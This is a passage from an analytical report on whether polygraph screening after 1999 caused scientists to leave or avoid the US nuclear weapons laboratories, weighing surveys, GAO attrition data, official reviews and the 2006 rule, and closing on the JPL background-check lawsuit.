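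The survey's authors opposed the polygraph rule, which is a reason for caution about the wording of the questions but not for dismissing the results. The answers do not look like those of a staff determined to stop the rule. Only 2% said they would resign, though saying so did not commit them to it. Three in ten said the tests would improve security, which no one trying to stop them had reason to say. The random sample and the "maybe" option also made it harder for the authors to produce the result they wanted.

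### Would half the effect still matter?

Easterling argued that the effects would still be substantial even if they were half as large as the survey indicated. Halving the 27% loss of applicants gives 13.5%, so the laboratory would need to reach about 16% more people to keep the same number of applicants, which would be a manageable burden in a tight job market. Halving the 2% resignation rate gives 1%, or ten resignations for every 1,000 people facing the test.

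Sandia was already planning to cut its workforce by 6%, from 7,572 to 7,117 full-time posts, and Robinson expected ordinary attrition to cover the cut. A loss of 1% would be small by comparison, but it could still do serious damage if it included the only people who understood a particular weapon.

Easterling offered no evidence that half was the right discount, and Sandia's experience suggests that a larger one might be needed for some staff. For more than a decade the laboratory had polygraphed people who worked on certain secret intelligence and defence programmes. Robinson said that 188 people had taken these tests, that the tests were voluntary, and that "we've never had anyone not volunteer" (Sandia Lab News). If 15% of those asked had refused, the survey's figure for internal posts, about 33 people would have refused in addition to the 188 who agreed.

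The 188 were probably unusual, though. Staff who disliked polygraphs could avoid the programmes that used them, and Robinson would not have counted someone who never expressed an interest. A small programme in a large laboratory can also fill its posts with people who don't mind being tested. The absence of refusals shows that Sandia could staff a limited amount of work that required polygraphs without visible trouble. It is much weaker evidence of how staff would respond to a rule that might cover thousands of people already in their jobs.

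Easterling urged the Department of Energy and Congress to collect more objective data on hiring and retention. When the Department replied in December to comments on these subjects, it mentioned neither his survey nor his request.

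## Departures and hiring at the weapons laboratories

In a normal year, about 4% of the staff left the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos was losing about 300 of its 7,700 employees a year in the late 1980s, according to a short item in The Scientist. Katie Hafner reported the same traditional rate for all three laboratories in September 2000, in a news article that HPCwire's *Commercial News* (2000) reprinted. If the polygraph drove out many scientists, attrition should have risen above 4% after 1999.

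A rise in departures would not have been enough to show that the polygraph was driving scientists away, because a government panel had expected heavy losses before they faced any tests. Congress had set up the panel, known as the Chiles Commission, to study the loss of nuclear weapons expertise, and it reported in March 1999. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, summarises the findings in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005). Years of cuts had left a smaller and older workforce, and many employees feared for their jobs. The Commission projected many retirements over the next few years. It also expected recruiting to get harder, since weapons work was generally open only to US citizens and fewer of them were graduating in science and engineering.

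### How many people left

In June 1999 Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, said that none of the laboratory's 7,000 employees had quit because of the suspicions that followed a report on Chinese spying, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). His remark is useful only as a baseline, because he made it two months before the Department of Energy proposed polygraph tests for the scientists.

By April 2000, more Sandia employees were changing jobs than ever before, particularly younger ones, according to the laboratory's director, Paul Robinson. *A tough year for Sandia* (Frazier and Murphy, 2000) reports that he considered the number "still not alarming", but he gave no figure. He attributed the increase to Silicon Valley, whose workers were moving to the Livermore area and trying to recruit their neighbours from Sandia's California site. Tom Reitter had predicted at the Livermore hearing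 that the polygraph would drive out younger employees first, but a boom in start-ups would also draw them away first.

Hafner found the heaviest losses in computing. At Los Alamos, attrition among scientists in the computing division had more than doubled in two years, and 14 of the 34 full-time staff in the Advanced Computing Laboratory had left in the previous year or were preparing to leave. Attrition had reached 11% in some of Sandia's computing groups and 12% in parts of Livermore. Hafner also wrote that overall attrition had recently been in double digits, but she gave specific figures only for particular groups.

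John Browne, who ran Los Alamos, said in Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000) that the laboratory's overall attrition had not changed appreciably in five years, though it had lost some people in key fields such as computer science. That is consistent with a group of 34 losing 14 people, because 14 people are 41% of the group but only 0.2% of a laboratory of 7,000. Attrition of 10% across Los Alamos would have meant about 700 departures in a year, which is hard to reconcile with Browne's statement.

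Browne had some reason to sound reassuring in an interview about his own laboratory. Fleck (2000) reported in *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* that he was one of several officials who told members of Congress in August 2000 that the laboratories were losing staff and struggling to attract talent. The officials were also complaining about cuts in research money, which gave them a reason to stress the losses.

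The best figures come from GAO, which collected data on "critically skilled" workers at the three laboratories and five other nuclear weapons sites. These workers have skills that are hard to find in the job market and usually take another two or three years to develop at work. Between October 1999 and September 2003, their turnover was 3.92% a year, including retirements. All three laboratories had lower rates than the Nevada Test Site, which had the highest at 5.35%.

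GAO's data also allow rough estimates by laboratory. Sandia lost 438 critically skilled people in the four years, or about 110 a year, from a group that numbered 2,553 at the end. That is 4.3% a year, and the true rate was probably a little higher because the group had been growing. If GAO weighted each site by its number of workers, the overall rate implies a loss of about 3.7% a year for Livermore and Los Alamos together.

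| Laboratory and group | Period | Attrition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, all staff | Late 1980s | about 4% | The Scientist |
| All three, all staff | Before the boom | about 4% | HPCwire |
| Los Alamos, all staff | 1995–2000 | no appreciable change | Route Fifty |
| Los Alamos, one computing group | 1999–2000 | 41%, including people about to leave | HPCwire |
| Sandia, some computing groups | 2000 | 11% | HPCwire |
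| Livermore, some parts | 2000 | 12% | HPCwire |
| Sandia, critically skilled staff | 1999–2003 | about 4.3% | Calculated from GAO |
| Livermore and Los Alamos, critically skilled staff | 1999–2003 | about 3.7% | Estimated from GAO |

During the first four years of testing, the laboratories lost their specialists at about the usual rate. However, GAO's data begin after the Department had proposed the rule, so they do not allow a comparison with the years before the proposal. They also average the end of the technology boom with the slump that followed, when fewer other jobs were available. GAO counted only people who left the site, not those who stayed at the laboratory but moved to research that did not require testing.

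### Hiring and postdoctoral researchers

In August 2000, Joan Woodard, Sandia's second most senior official, said it had hired fewer than 100 people that year, compared with more than 400 the year before. She attributed the drop to the budget. Sandia was trying to cut about 450 posts at the time, so it would have hired few people however many graduates wanted to work there. But Fleck listed mandatory polygraphs for some workers among the burdens on Sandia's recruiters, along with spy scandals, travel restrictions and rival employers who offered stock options.

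Hiring recovered while the testing rule was in force. Over the four years GAO examined, Sandia hired 866 critically skilled people, almost twice as many as it lost. If it hired fewer than 100 people in the first year, it must have hired roughly 250 a year in the next three, after Congress had widened the testing requirement. The polygraph evidently did not stop Sandia from filling technical posts, but these figures do not show whether the laboratory had to settle for weaker candidates, as Easterling had feared. Almost all of the 20 weapons programme managers GAO interviewed across the eight sites thought they had the skilled workforce they needed. But they worked for contractors whose bonuses depended partly on meeting staffing needs, which gave them a reason to be positive.

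The clearest loss at Los Alamos was among postdoctoral researchers, who are recent PhDs on temporary contracts. Many later join the permanent staff. In *Laboratory Report*, Browne (2001) told a Senate subcommittee that the number paid from the laboratory's discretionary research fund was down 38% in the 2000 fiscal year. In 2001 the total number of postdoctoral researchers was still down 25%, though it seemed to be returning to earlier levels. He blamed a cut in the fund and a fall in qualified applicants, who were "discouraged we assume by the flood of negative publicity".

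The funding cut probably explains most of this decline. Congress had cut the fund by a third, from 6% to 4% of the laboratory's budget. The number of researchers who remained was about 7% lower than it would have been if it had also fallen by a third. Bad publicity, the Lee case and the polygraph would together have to explain that 7%. The polygraph's share was probably small, because the fund paid for basic research and few of these researchers would have held posts that required a test.

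Los Alamos also told the Department in July 2000 that it was struggling to recruit computer scientists and that they were leaving at twice the rate of other workers. It asked for permission to raise their salaries, pay hiring bonuses and offer relocation benefits. The Department agreed to the raises and bonuses within weeks. These requests all concerned money, but the laboratory's managers had no power to change the polygraph rule and may have asked only for what they could get.

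Livermore typically received 300 to 400 applications a year for three to five places on a postdoctoral fellowship that began in 1998. This suggests that many young scientists were still interested, but GAO gives no yearly counts that would show whether applications fell.

Nobody seems to have published annual figures for applications or accepted job offers at any of the three laboratories. Those figures would have been the most direct way to check the claim by 27% of Sandia's staff that they would not have applied under a polygraph requirement. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recruitment and Retention of Scientific and Technical Personnel* (2001) cannot substitute for them, because it covers the Department's federal employees and most weapons scientists worked for contractors.

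### Individual departures

Douglas Post, a Livermore manager, told the hearing in September 1999 that four of his best people had left in two months. By the following January he had lost five, according to Daukantas in *Energy labs tighten up*. At the usual rate of 4% a year, a group of about 100 would lose four people, so five was not far above normal, though losing four in two months was unusual. Post now blamed low morale, Silicon Valley, delays in clearances and computer accounts, and the security stand-downs, when the Department had ordered work to stop. He did not mention the polygraph, which had been his main subject at the hearing. By January, Richardson had cut the planned number of polygraph tests.

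David Cooper, who ran Livermore's computing division, told Daukantas that people who came to work there understood the restrictions, "or they don't come to work here". He meant this as reassurance, but his remark does not show how many people stayed away.

Pete Beckman, a computer scientist, left Los Alamos in April 2000 with four colleagues to join a software company nearby. They had been writing software to simulate nuclear weapons tests. Beckman told Hafner that he hadn't minded earning 30% less than in industry, "but you can only put up with so much". Hafner referred generally to the Lee case but did not otherwise report what Beckman had put up with. Dave Rakestraw, who left Sandia to start a company with five colleagues, mentioned the prosecution of Lee, competition for research money and the hope of getting rich. None of the people Hafner quoted mentioned the polygraph.

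Hoffman reported that several scientists had given up weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999 but did not say whether they left the laboratory or moved to other research there.

The departure most closely linked to the polygraph is that of Alan Zelicoff, a physician and senior scientist at Sandia who resigned in 2003. In *The Polygraph vs. National Security*, Zelicoff writes that he published a newspaper article attacking the tests that May, and that within days his supervisor suspended him without pay for "insubordination" and barred him from a disease-reporting system he had invented. He says he told state health officials about the ban, kept criticising the polygraph in public and was suspended again, then resigned after Sandia's president did not answer his appeal. His account gives Sandia's side only as the charge of insubordination, so it is not enough to establish whether the laboratory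 punished him for his views or for breaking its rules.

Zelicoff left over how Sandia treated a critic of the policy, a reason for leaving that neither the survey nor the panel of senior scientists had addressed. He does not say that he refused a polygraph test or had to take one.

Other employees told Zelicoff that examiners had questioned them for up to four hours, asked about their medical histories and accused them of lying. Those who failed had to come back for a second or third test. This would fit with the Department's claim in 2000 that nobody had failed, if officials counted only final results. According to Zelicoff, no one complained because they feared for their jobs. One of them, a Sandia scientist of 26 years, saw no point in complaining because the laboratory had allowed the tests. Zelicoff does not report that any of them resigned, but anyone who did leave after such a session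 may have been equally unwilling to tell the laboratory why.

### Other causes of the same losses

The polygraph rule came during the laboratories' worst two years in a long time. A senior scientist earning $90,000 could make 50% more at a private company, often with stock options. New recruits could wait a year or more for the clearance they needed to do the work they had come for.

The cut in the discretionary fund mattered to recruiting because the fund let scientists pursue their own ideas. Bill Press, the deputy director of Los Alamos, called basic research "the hook" that brought people in. Sandia Lab News reported that Congress had also cut travel by 30%, which made it harder for scientists to attend conferences and keep up with colleagues elsewhere. In a speech in the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000), Senator Pete Domenici of New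 Mexico blamed the security problems, the research cuts and the travel limits for the laboratories' "great difficulty recruiting and retaining" scientists.

Los Alamos stopped hiring foreign nationals in November 1999. Allen Hartford, who directed its science programmes, said this had little effect on postdoctoral hiring because only three of the 56 applicants in December were foreign. But some physical science departments drew half their graduate students from abroad, so foreign candidates may have already known not to apply. In June 1999, the laboratory's senior scientists had warned in the Los Alamos National Laboratory Fellows' *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* that the laboratory would lose its scientific vitality without strong ties to universities. The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs* described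 how Joe Thompson, a Los Alamos physicist, lost a foreign colleague and had to withdraw an offer he had spent almost a year negotiating. Thompson's research was unclassified, so the polygraph probably doesn't explain either loss.

The Lee case also put off Asian American scientists. Campaigners launched a boycott of the laboratories in March 2000, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002), and Democracy Now!'s *Downloading While Asian* reported that two scholarly organisations were calling on Asian American scientists to join it. That July, Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) cited a New York Times article on the falling number of Asian and Asian American scientists applying for or accepting jobs at Los Alamos. This loss is hard to separate completely from the effect of the polygraph, since two Asian American speakers at the Livermore hearing had given their own reasons to fear the test.

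In May 2000, a wildfire damaged the Los Alamos laboratory and the town, where many of its employees lived. The search for two missing hard drives followed. The drives turned up on 16 June in a place that staff had already searched more than once, according to *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Browne, 2000).

| Event | Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology boom | Until 2000 | 50% more pay for senior scientists | HPCwire |
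| Clearance delays | 1999–2004 | 13 months for one Livermore recruit; later 1 to 2 years | Daukantas; GAO |
| Security stand-downs | 1999 | Two at Livermore by September | Post, at the Livermore hearing |
| Cut in discretionary research money | 2000 fiscal year; later reversed | From 6% to 4% of budget | Sandia Lab News |
| Travel cut | 2000 fiscal year; later eased | 30% | Sandia Lab News |
| Halt to hiring foreign nationals at Los Alamos | From November 1999 | 3 of 56 postdoctoral applicants | Daukantas |
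| Boycott over the Lee case | From March 2000 | No count of lost applicants | Berkeley Daily Planet |
| Los Alamos fire | May 2000 | Months of disruption | Browne |
| Missing hard drives | Found June 2000 | No count of departures | Browne |

The order of events helps somewhat to separate these causes. By January 2001 Congress had restored the research fund to 6% and relaxed the travel limits, according to a speech Domenici gave to Sandia's staff, reprinted in the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senator Domenici Discusses Lab Morale* (2001). The technology boom was also ending. But Congress had extended the polygraph requirement to thousands more people in October 2000. Postdoctoral numbers at Los Alamos still began to recover, and Sandia went on to hire twice as many specialists as it lost. If the polygraph had been the main cause of the recruiting trouble, the trouble should have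 continued or got worse.

This is evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a modest one. More scientists would have returned to the laboratories because of the slump in the technology industry, which could have hidden a continuing loss from the polygraph. The Department could also test only about 1,000 people a year, so many recruits may not have expected to be tested.

### Why total attrition could not show the effect

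If the Department tested 800 to 1,000 people and 2% resigned, as 2% in the Sandia survey said they would, it would lose 16 to 20 people. The three laboratories had roughly 22,000 employees, and at 4% a year about 880 would have left anyway. Twenty more departures would raise attrition from 4.0% to 4.1%, even if all 20 people worked at the laboratories and left in the same year.

The number of departures also varies by chance. If each employee independently has a 4% chance of leaving in a given year, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation from year to year, is

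√(22,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 29 people.

That variation would hide an extra 20 departures. The increase would have to be about 80 people, or 8% of 1,000 people tested, to show clearly in a comparison of one year with the next. In practice it would have to be even larger, because pay, budgets and the job market also change from year to year.

Total attrition can, however, rule out a mass exodus. If 2% of the staff of Los Alamos had quit over the prospect of a test, about 150 people would have left in addition to the usual 300, and attrition would have risen from 4% to 6%. Browne reported no appreciable change. Most other events of those years would have raised attrition, so the polygraph probably caused only part of any increase. The main exception is pay. Sandia, for example, had given its technical staff very large raises two years in a row, which may have kept some people from leaving.

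### The comparison that could have settled it

The same 20 resignations would have been much easier to see among the people who faced the test. A group of 1,000 normally loses about 40 people a year, so 20 more would raise its attrition from 4% to 6%. Comparing that group with similar staff whose posts required no test, both before and after the rule, would also have removed the effect of the technology boom. With invented figures, it works like this:

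| Group | Attrition before the rule | Attrition after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that required a test | 4% | 8% | +4 points |
| Similar posts that did not | 4% | 6% | +2 points |

Attrition rose by two percentage points among untested staff, who had the same job offers from Silicon Valley, and by four points among tested staff. The two-point difference is the estimate of the polygraph's effect. With 1,000 tested employees, 10,000 untested employees and a year of data both before and after the rule, the estimate's standard error (its typical error from chance) would be about 1.1 points. A two-point effect would fall just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance, about two standard errors. With two years of data for each period, the standard error would fall to about 0.8 points, and the same effect would pass the threshold.

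The tested and untested groups would need a similar mix of professions, because computer scientists at Los Alamos left twice as often as other staff whether or not they faced a test. Researchers would also need to group people by the job they held before August 1999. Otherwise, someone who moved to untested work to escape the polygraph would count as an untested employee who stayed. Counting these moves separately would show how many people left the weapons programme but remained at the laboratory. For recruiting, researchers could compare the number of applicants per vacancy and the share of offers accepted for jobs with and without the polygraph requirement.

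No published study appears to have compared turnover in posts that required a polygraph test with turnover in posts that did not. GAO came closest. It obtained attrition and hiring data from every site, but it reported turnover by site and did not separate the two kinds of post. The Department knew which posts required a test, and its contractors held the personnel records, so the comparison could have been made without a new survey or asking employees their views of the polygraph.

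## What the official reviews concluded and why the testing was cut back

Official reviewers examined polygraph screening of nuclear weapons staff several times but apparently never measured how many people it drove away. They relied on interviews, research into the polygraph's accuracy and their own judgement of the risk of losing people. The Energy Department still cut back its polygraph programme after hearing from them.

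### Oak Ridge, 1947 to 1953

The Energy Department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was using the polygraph half a century before 1999 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it processed uranium for weapons. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Energy Department had never screened applicants or employees by polygraph before 1999, which may be true of the Department itself, since it dates from 1977.

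One Oak Ridge plant already had a polygraph programme by June 1947. In a memorandum to the security division that month, *Continued and Extended Use of the Polygraph*, Sapirie (1947), who headed the operations division, considered whether the programme should continue. He saw no case for tests that repeated the FBI's checks on character and loyalty, but he recommended testing to guard against the theft of enriched uranium. He thought that fear of discovery would discourage thieves, and that loyal employees could use the test to prove their innocence if material went missing.

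The Atomic Energy Commission also used the polygraph to screen job applicants for some sensitive work at Oak Ridge, according to minutes of one of its advisory committees from the early 1950s. The committee wanted more study before the Commission adopted the test at its other sites. A panel of outside experts, which included a law professor and the medical director of the Michigan State Police, advised the Commission against using it routinely to screen staff.

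The Commission ended general screening in 1953, and its stated reasons seem to have included harm to morale and recruitment. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico quoted its finding at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), that false positives were harmful "to employee morale, personnel recruitment, lab and public relations". The quotation is second-hand and includes no figures. The people tested may have been mostly production workers rather than scientists, since theft from the plants was a main concern.

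Bingaman asked the Deputy Energy Secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, who was then redesigning the Department's programme, whether he had considered the 1953 decision. McSlarrow said he had not looked at it specifically.

### The Redmond panel

The House intelligence committee set up a team in the last three months of 1999 to check how well the Department of Energy was improving its defences against spies. The team consisted of one committee staff member from each party and Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. They interviewed officials in Washington, employees of the three weapons laboratories, and staff of the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency.

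The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000) describes laboratory staff as having "a very negative attitude towards the polygraph". Livermore employees wore buttons reading "Just say no to the polygraph". Others told the panel that the country needed them more than they needed it, or that stock options in Silicon Valley were tempting. Several believed that many scientists would quit, leaving the Department unable to maintain the nuclear stockpile. The panel recorded these predictions but did not count any resignations.

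A senior Energy Department official dismissed the laboratories' warnings about hiring, remarking that it was already hard to recruit and keep scientists in that economy, "so what's the difference?" But an extra burden does more harm to an employer in a strong job market, because scientists with several other offers can leave over a small annoyance that they would put up with in a slump.

The panel nevertheless called the polygraph "an essential element" of the Department's defences, but said the test would not work until staff accepted it. It thought some resistance was unreasonable and criticised employees who considered themselves indispensable. It put most of the blame on the Department, which had kept changing its policy, explained it badly and left laboratory managers out of the planning. The panel recommended that those managers help choose who took the test and that the Department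 try harder to explain the test's value.

The panel agreed with the scientists that the polygraph was not precise or reliable by their standards, and it expected a significant number of false positives. A better explanation might have calmed some people, but it would not have resolved these objections. Dianna Blair of Sandia had already come away from a technical briefing with less confidence in the test than before.

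The panel compared the laboratories with the National Security Agency, whose mathematicians it considered a very similar workforce. It noted that these mathematicians treated the polygraph as a given because they had encountered it from the start of their employment. New recruits would have brought that attitude to the laboratories only slowly. At the usual attrition of 4% a year, half of the original staff would still be there after 17 years, assuming everyone was equally likely to leave (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50).

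### Two commissions that disagreed

The Commission on Science and Security, headed by John Hamre, advised the Energy Secretary on the laboratories in 2002. It recommended that the Department use the polygraph mainly for investigations and only "sparingly as a screening tool", for people with access to the most sensitive secrets. Its reasons, which the National Research Council quotes, were the "severe morale problems" that screening had caused, the staff's refusal to accept it and the lack of conclusive evidence that it worked.

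The Redmond panel had treated low morale as a reason to explain the programme better, but Hamre's commission treated it as a reason to test fewer people. The commission was also describing harm that had already happened, while the panel had mostly heard predictions of harm. Despite the low morale, the laboratories lost specialists at about the usual rate in these years.

Another commission, led by former FBI director William Webster, reported on security at the FBI in 2002. It recommended more polygraph screening there, although it knew that the CIA had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years, and the commission called the effect on morale "devastating".

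This is the most concrete harm to a workforce described in any of the reviews. Even if none of those officers resigned, the CIA lost much of their work. Webster's commission concluded that the FBI could avoid the same trouble by testing only the people who posed the greatest risk and not punishing anyone on the polygraph result alone. The National Research Council agreed with both precautions, but pointed out that testing fewer people does not reduce the risk for each person still tested.

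### The National Research Council

In November 2000 the Energy Department commissioned a review of the research on whether polygraph tests work, particularly for screening. The National Research Council appointed a committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon statistician Stephen Fienberg, that released its findings in October 2002. The committee judged the test too inaccurate for screening federal employees because an agency would have to either accuse too many loyal people or miss too many serious threats.

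The committee also warned that the screening tests could lower morale and productivity, and could deter "people with scarce and highly valuable skills" from joining or staying (National Research Council). It considered the loss of essential staff a danger to national security, along with the false confidence that officials might place in people who passed.

The committee thought false positives would usually do less harm among applicants than among existing staff, because applicants had not yet received the laboratory's training or learned its secrets. It expected false positives to do more harm in jobs that needed long preparation. For example, wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist probably hurts both the employer and the applicant more than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener, because nuclear physicists and jobs for them are both hard to find.

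The committee expected the harm to morale and productivity to be greatest when examiners set the test to catch most spies, because they would then also accuse many innocent people. But the Department set its test leniently and reported few positive results. By the committee's reasoning, the damage at the weapons laboratories should have been smaller than at an agency with a stricter test.

The committee raised all of these harms as possibilities and did not estimate how likely or how large they were. Nobody had asked it for a formal policy analysis, and it advised against a numerical comparison of costs and benefits, partly because the data were too weak. Its warnings about staff therefore lack the authority of its findings on accuracy, which rested on a review of 57 studies.

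The committee also thought that screening might deter poor security risks from applying, which would count in the polygraph's favour. But Fienberg told the Senate hearing that the committee had found no scientific evidence of a deterrent effect, and that nobody had seriously investigated the question.

The committee expected evidence against the polygraph to weaken any deterrent effect on spies in the long run, as people stopped believing in the test. The same evidence gives honest scientists more reason to fear a false positive, so a well-publicised scientific critique could also make the test more likely to put off the people a laboratory wants to hire.

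At the hearing, Bingaman criticized the polygraph, guessing that it deterred as many people from working at the laboratories as it deterred spies from applying. He admitted that he had no scientific basis for this. The test probably deters far more honest recruits than spies, because honest applicants vastly outnumber spies. Equal numbers would be an argument for the polygraph, since the laboratories would lose only one honest recruit for every spy they kept out.

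### How much the reviewers' agreement adds

The reviewers broadly agreed that polygraph screening put morale or staffing at risk, but much of their evidence came from the same sources. The Redmond panel interviewed employees during the protests and mentioned a critical paper by Sandia scientists, probably the senior scientists' report of October 1999. The panel's list of interviewees does not mention anyone who had left a laboratory or turned down a job at one. The National Research Council discussed the morale problems that Hamre's commission had reported. McSlarrow then drew on the Council's work and on conversations with laboratory directors and employees.

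The Redmond panel's account of staff opinion deserves more weight than the rest. Redmond came from an agency that relied on the polygraph, and his panel wanted the Department's programme to succeed, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the hostility. Its account is therefore good evidence that many scientists disliked the test, but it is not good evidence that they left because of it.

### From over 20,000 people to a "specific cause"

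Congress began to reverse its policy in December 2001. It ordered the Department to design a new polygraph programme that took account of the National Research Council's forthcoming findings. The 1999 and 2000 requirements would lapse once the new programme was fully in place.

In April 2003 the Department of Energy issued a formal notice, *Polygraph Examination Regulations*, to consider whether to keep or change its existing rules. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping them, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He argued that this was compatible with the Council's advice because the Department used a positive result only to prompt further investigation. Fienberg's committee was dismayed that two years of work had apparently changed nothing, and both New Mexico senators objected.

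Abraham then asked McSlarrow to review the policy. McSlarrow consulted the directors of the three weapons laboratories, especially Paul Robinson of Sandia, as well as polygraph and counterintelligence specialists. He and Abraham had also taken a polygraph test. On 4 September, McSlarrow told the Senate hearing that he would recommend cutting the number of people who had to take the test from over 20,000 to about 4,500.

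In *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*, his full statement to the hearing, McSlarrow (2003) says regular tests would continue for everyone in counterintelligence, intelligence and special access posts, and for fewer than 1,000 people who routinely used the Department's own Top Secret information. He would no longer automatically include people whose work involved nuclear materials but not the most sensitive secrets.

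He also proposed a new pool of about 6,000 people whom the Department could select at random for a test, including staff with routine access to certain weapons data and administrators of classified computer systems. With this pool, about 10,500 people could still have faced a polygraph, roughly half the original number.

| Date | Step | Who could face a test | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
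| April 2003 | Proposal to keep the programme | Over 20,000 people | War in Iraq and terrorism |
| September 2003 | McSlarrow's plan | About 4,500 people, and 6,000 more by random selection | The polygraph's errors and their cost to staff and security |
| January 2005 | Formal proposal | Much the same groups | Similar to McSlarrow's |
| October 2006 | Final rule | People who met one of five conditions; 2,000 to 2,500 expected to take a test in 2006–2007 | The National Research Council's advice and the practice of intelligence agencies |

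Bingaman welcomed the plan but thought the Council's findings implied that the Department should end screening rather than reduce it. McSlarrow replied that a false positive would do little harm if the Department never denied anyone a job or access to secrets based on the test result alone. He proposed a review board for unresolved cases and wanted the laboratory's director consulted on each one. When Bingaman said that this would not solve the morale problem, McSlarrow agreed, saying that staff would have to trust the Department's promise and "people either believe that or they will not".

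### Accuracy or the fear of losing staff?

Staff complaints helped start the cutback in testing. Senator Pete Domenici wrote that many employees had told him they were unsure whether to stay in national security work if they had to take a test of doubtful validity. He said this led him to draft the 2001 law with Bingaman.

Doubts about the polygraph's accuracy seem to have influenced the Department's new policy more than concerns about morale did. McSlarrow said the Council's findings had "moved" him from his earlier opinion. He described how other agencies had used the polygraph to catch applicants sent by foreign governments and to obtain admissions from employees. He wrote that these successes would probably justify using the test to protect critical secrets, even allowing for its effect on morale, but the likelihood of errors changed his answer.

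Part of McSlarrow's concern about errors was that they could lead to the loss of staff. He wrote that false positives could deprive the country of people who "may not be easily replaced", either because they failed the test or because an investigation interrupted their careers. He also said he had considered that important people might choose other work because they objected to being tested. An accurate polygraph would have prevented the losses from false positives, but not necessarily those from objections to testing.

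The Department's second most senior official had little evidence that the polygraph had hurt retention or recruiting. He knew of "a couple of instances" in which people had moved to other work within the nuclear weapons complex to avoid it, and he assumed that someone had declined a job because of it. But he did not think the workforce had become unable to do its job. He might not have heard of every case, since people who leave do not always give their reasons. Still, he had just spent months reviewing the policy and had every reason to ask, so two or so cases in four years is very few.

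McSlarrow's plan also reflects these priorities. He decided who would take the test by how sensitive their information was, not by how hard they would be to replace. Many of the people he released from routine testing handled nuclear materials, while some of the scientists with the rarest knowledge would still have had to take the test. A plan designed mainly to keep scarce scientists would probably have exempted them first.

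According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department said that its 2006 final rule would follow the Council's recommendations, match the practice of intelligence agencies and greatly reduce the number of people tested. The reported reasons do not include recruitment or retention. Government Executive's *Fewer employees at Energy Department to undergo lie-detector tests* (2003) attributed the earlier change to recent scientific reports. Fox News' *energy department ends polygraph tests for high security workers* mentioned complaints about morale as well as the Council's findings.

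The Energy Department's public explanations may understate the influence of its staff, because an Energy Secretary can more easily defer to a scientific review than admit to giving in to his employees. But nothing in those explanations suggests that the Department cut back testing because it had found a serious loss of scientists.

### The rule since 2006

The final rule requires a polygraph only under one of five conditions:

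- A counterintelligence evaluation suggests that the person may have, for example, secret contacts with a foreign power.
- The person is to work on activities that involve another agency, and that agency requires a test.
- The person is to join another agency on assignment, and that agency asks the Department to give the test.
- The Department selects the employee at random for a counterintelligence evaluation that includes a polygraph.
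- The Department is investigating a specific incident.

The Department called this a "specific-cause" standard, but only the first and last conditions depend on something that has happened. An employee picked at random, or one who takes on work for an agency that requires a polygraph, may be under no suspicion. The rule therefore ended routine screening for most staff but kept some screening polygraphs.

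The number of tests may not have fallen much. In 2000 the Department had enough examiners for about 1,000 tests a year. If it gave 2,000 to 2,500 tests across 2006 and 2007, it averaged 1,000 to 1,250 a year, which is about the same. The main change for scientists was that far fewer could expect a polygraph as a normal condition of their job.

The 2006 rule appears to still apply. The Congressional Research Service described it as the Department's policy in a 2009 update, and the current regulations still limit questions to counterintelligence and bar officials from denying someone access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result. A scientist who wants to avoid the test entirely must still stay out of posts subject to random selection for testing and projects for agencies that require a polygraph.

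## What happened when other workforces faced new vetting

The Energy Department apparently never compared turnover between tested and untested scientists. But several other American workforces have faced new vetting or scrutiny since 2001, and court cases, publication records and hiring data give some idea of how they reacted.

### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory lawsuit

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory runs robotic missions to other planets. The California Institute of Technology manages it under contract and employs its staff. In January 2007 NASA changed the contract to require background checks for everyone there, including people in low-risk posts. NASA was applying a presidential directive that covered all workers at federal facilities.

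Staff had to disclose where they had lived, any illegal drug use in the past five years, and their school, medical, bank and criminal records, according to Physics Today's *Probing backgrounds* (2007). They also had to sign a form letting investigators collect almost any other personal information. Anyone who refused would lose their job. The check did not include a polygraph, but it applied to people in non-sensitive posts, many of whom had probably never agreed to a security investigation.

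In August 2007, 28 JPL employees sued to block security checks. They included senior scientists who had worked on the Voyager missions and the Cassini mission to Saturn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JPL scientists sue to block security checks for staff*. News reports often described all 28 as scientists, but Nextgov's *NASA employees continue HSPD-12 fight* (2008) described a mix of scientists, engineers and administrative staff.

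An appeals court suspended the checks on 5 October, two days after a lower court had refused to (Federation of American Scientists, *JPL Scientists Gain Reprieve from Intrusive Investigations*). It ruled for the staff again in June 2009 (Physics Today, *Courts rule in favor of JPL scientists*, 2009). The case, NASA v. Nelson, then went to the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously in 2011 that the checks could go ahead (LAist, *Supreme Court rules NASA can proceed with background checks*).

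All 28 plaintiffs had refused the checks, according to the International Business Times. In a statement on the Federation of American Scientists website (2007), they said that thousands of scientists would otherwise have had to choose between their privacy and their jobs. Even if the checks covered only 2,000 people, the plaintiffs would be 1.4% of them. But more than 28 people probably objected strongly, because the plaintiffs had brought a class action on behalf of everyone affected, and colleagues could benefit from it without joining.

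Nobody seems to have published a count of employees who resigned during or after the case. For more than three years, the court order spared staff from having to choose between accepting the check and leaving. By 2011, some of those who might have quit in 2007 had probably retired or left for other reasons. The lawsuit is therefore good evidence that a background check without a polygraph can provoke serious resistance, but it provides almost no evidence about attrition.

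### Biologists under the select-agent rules

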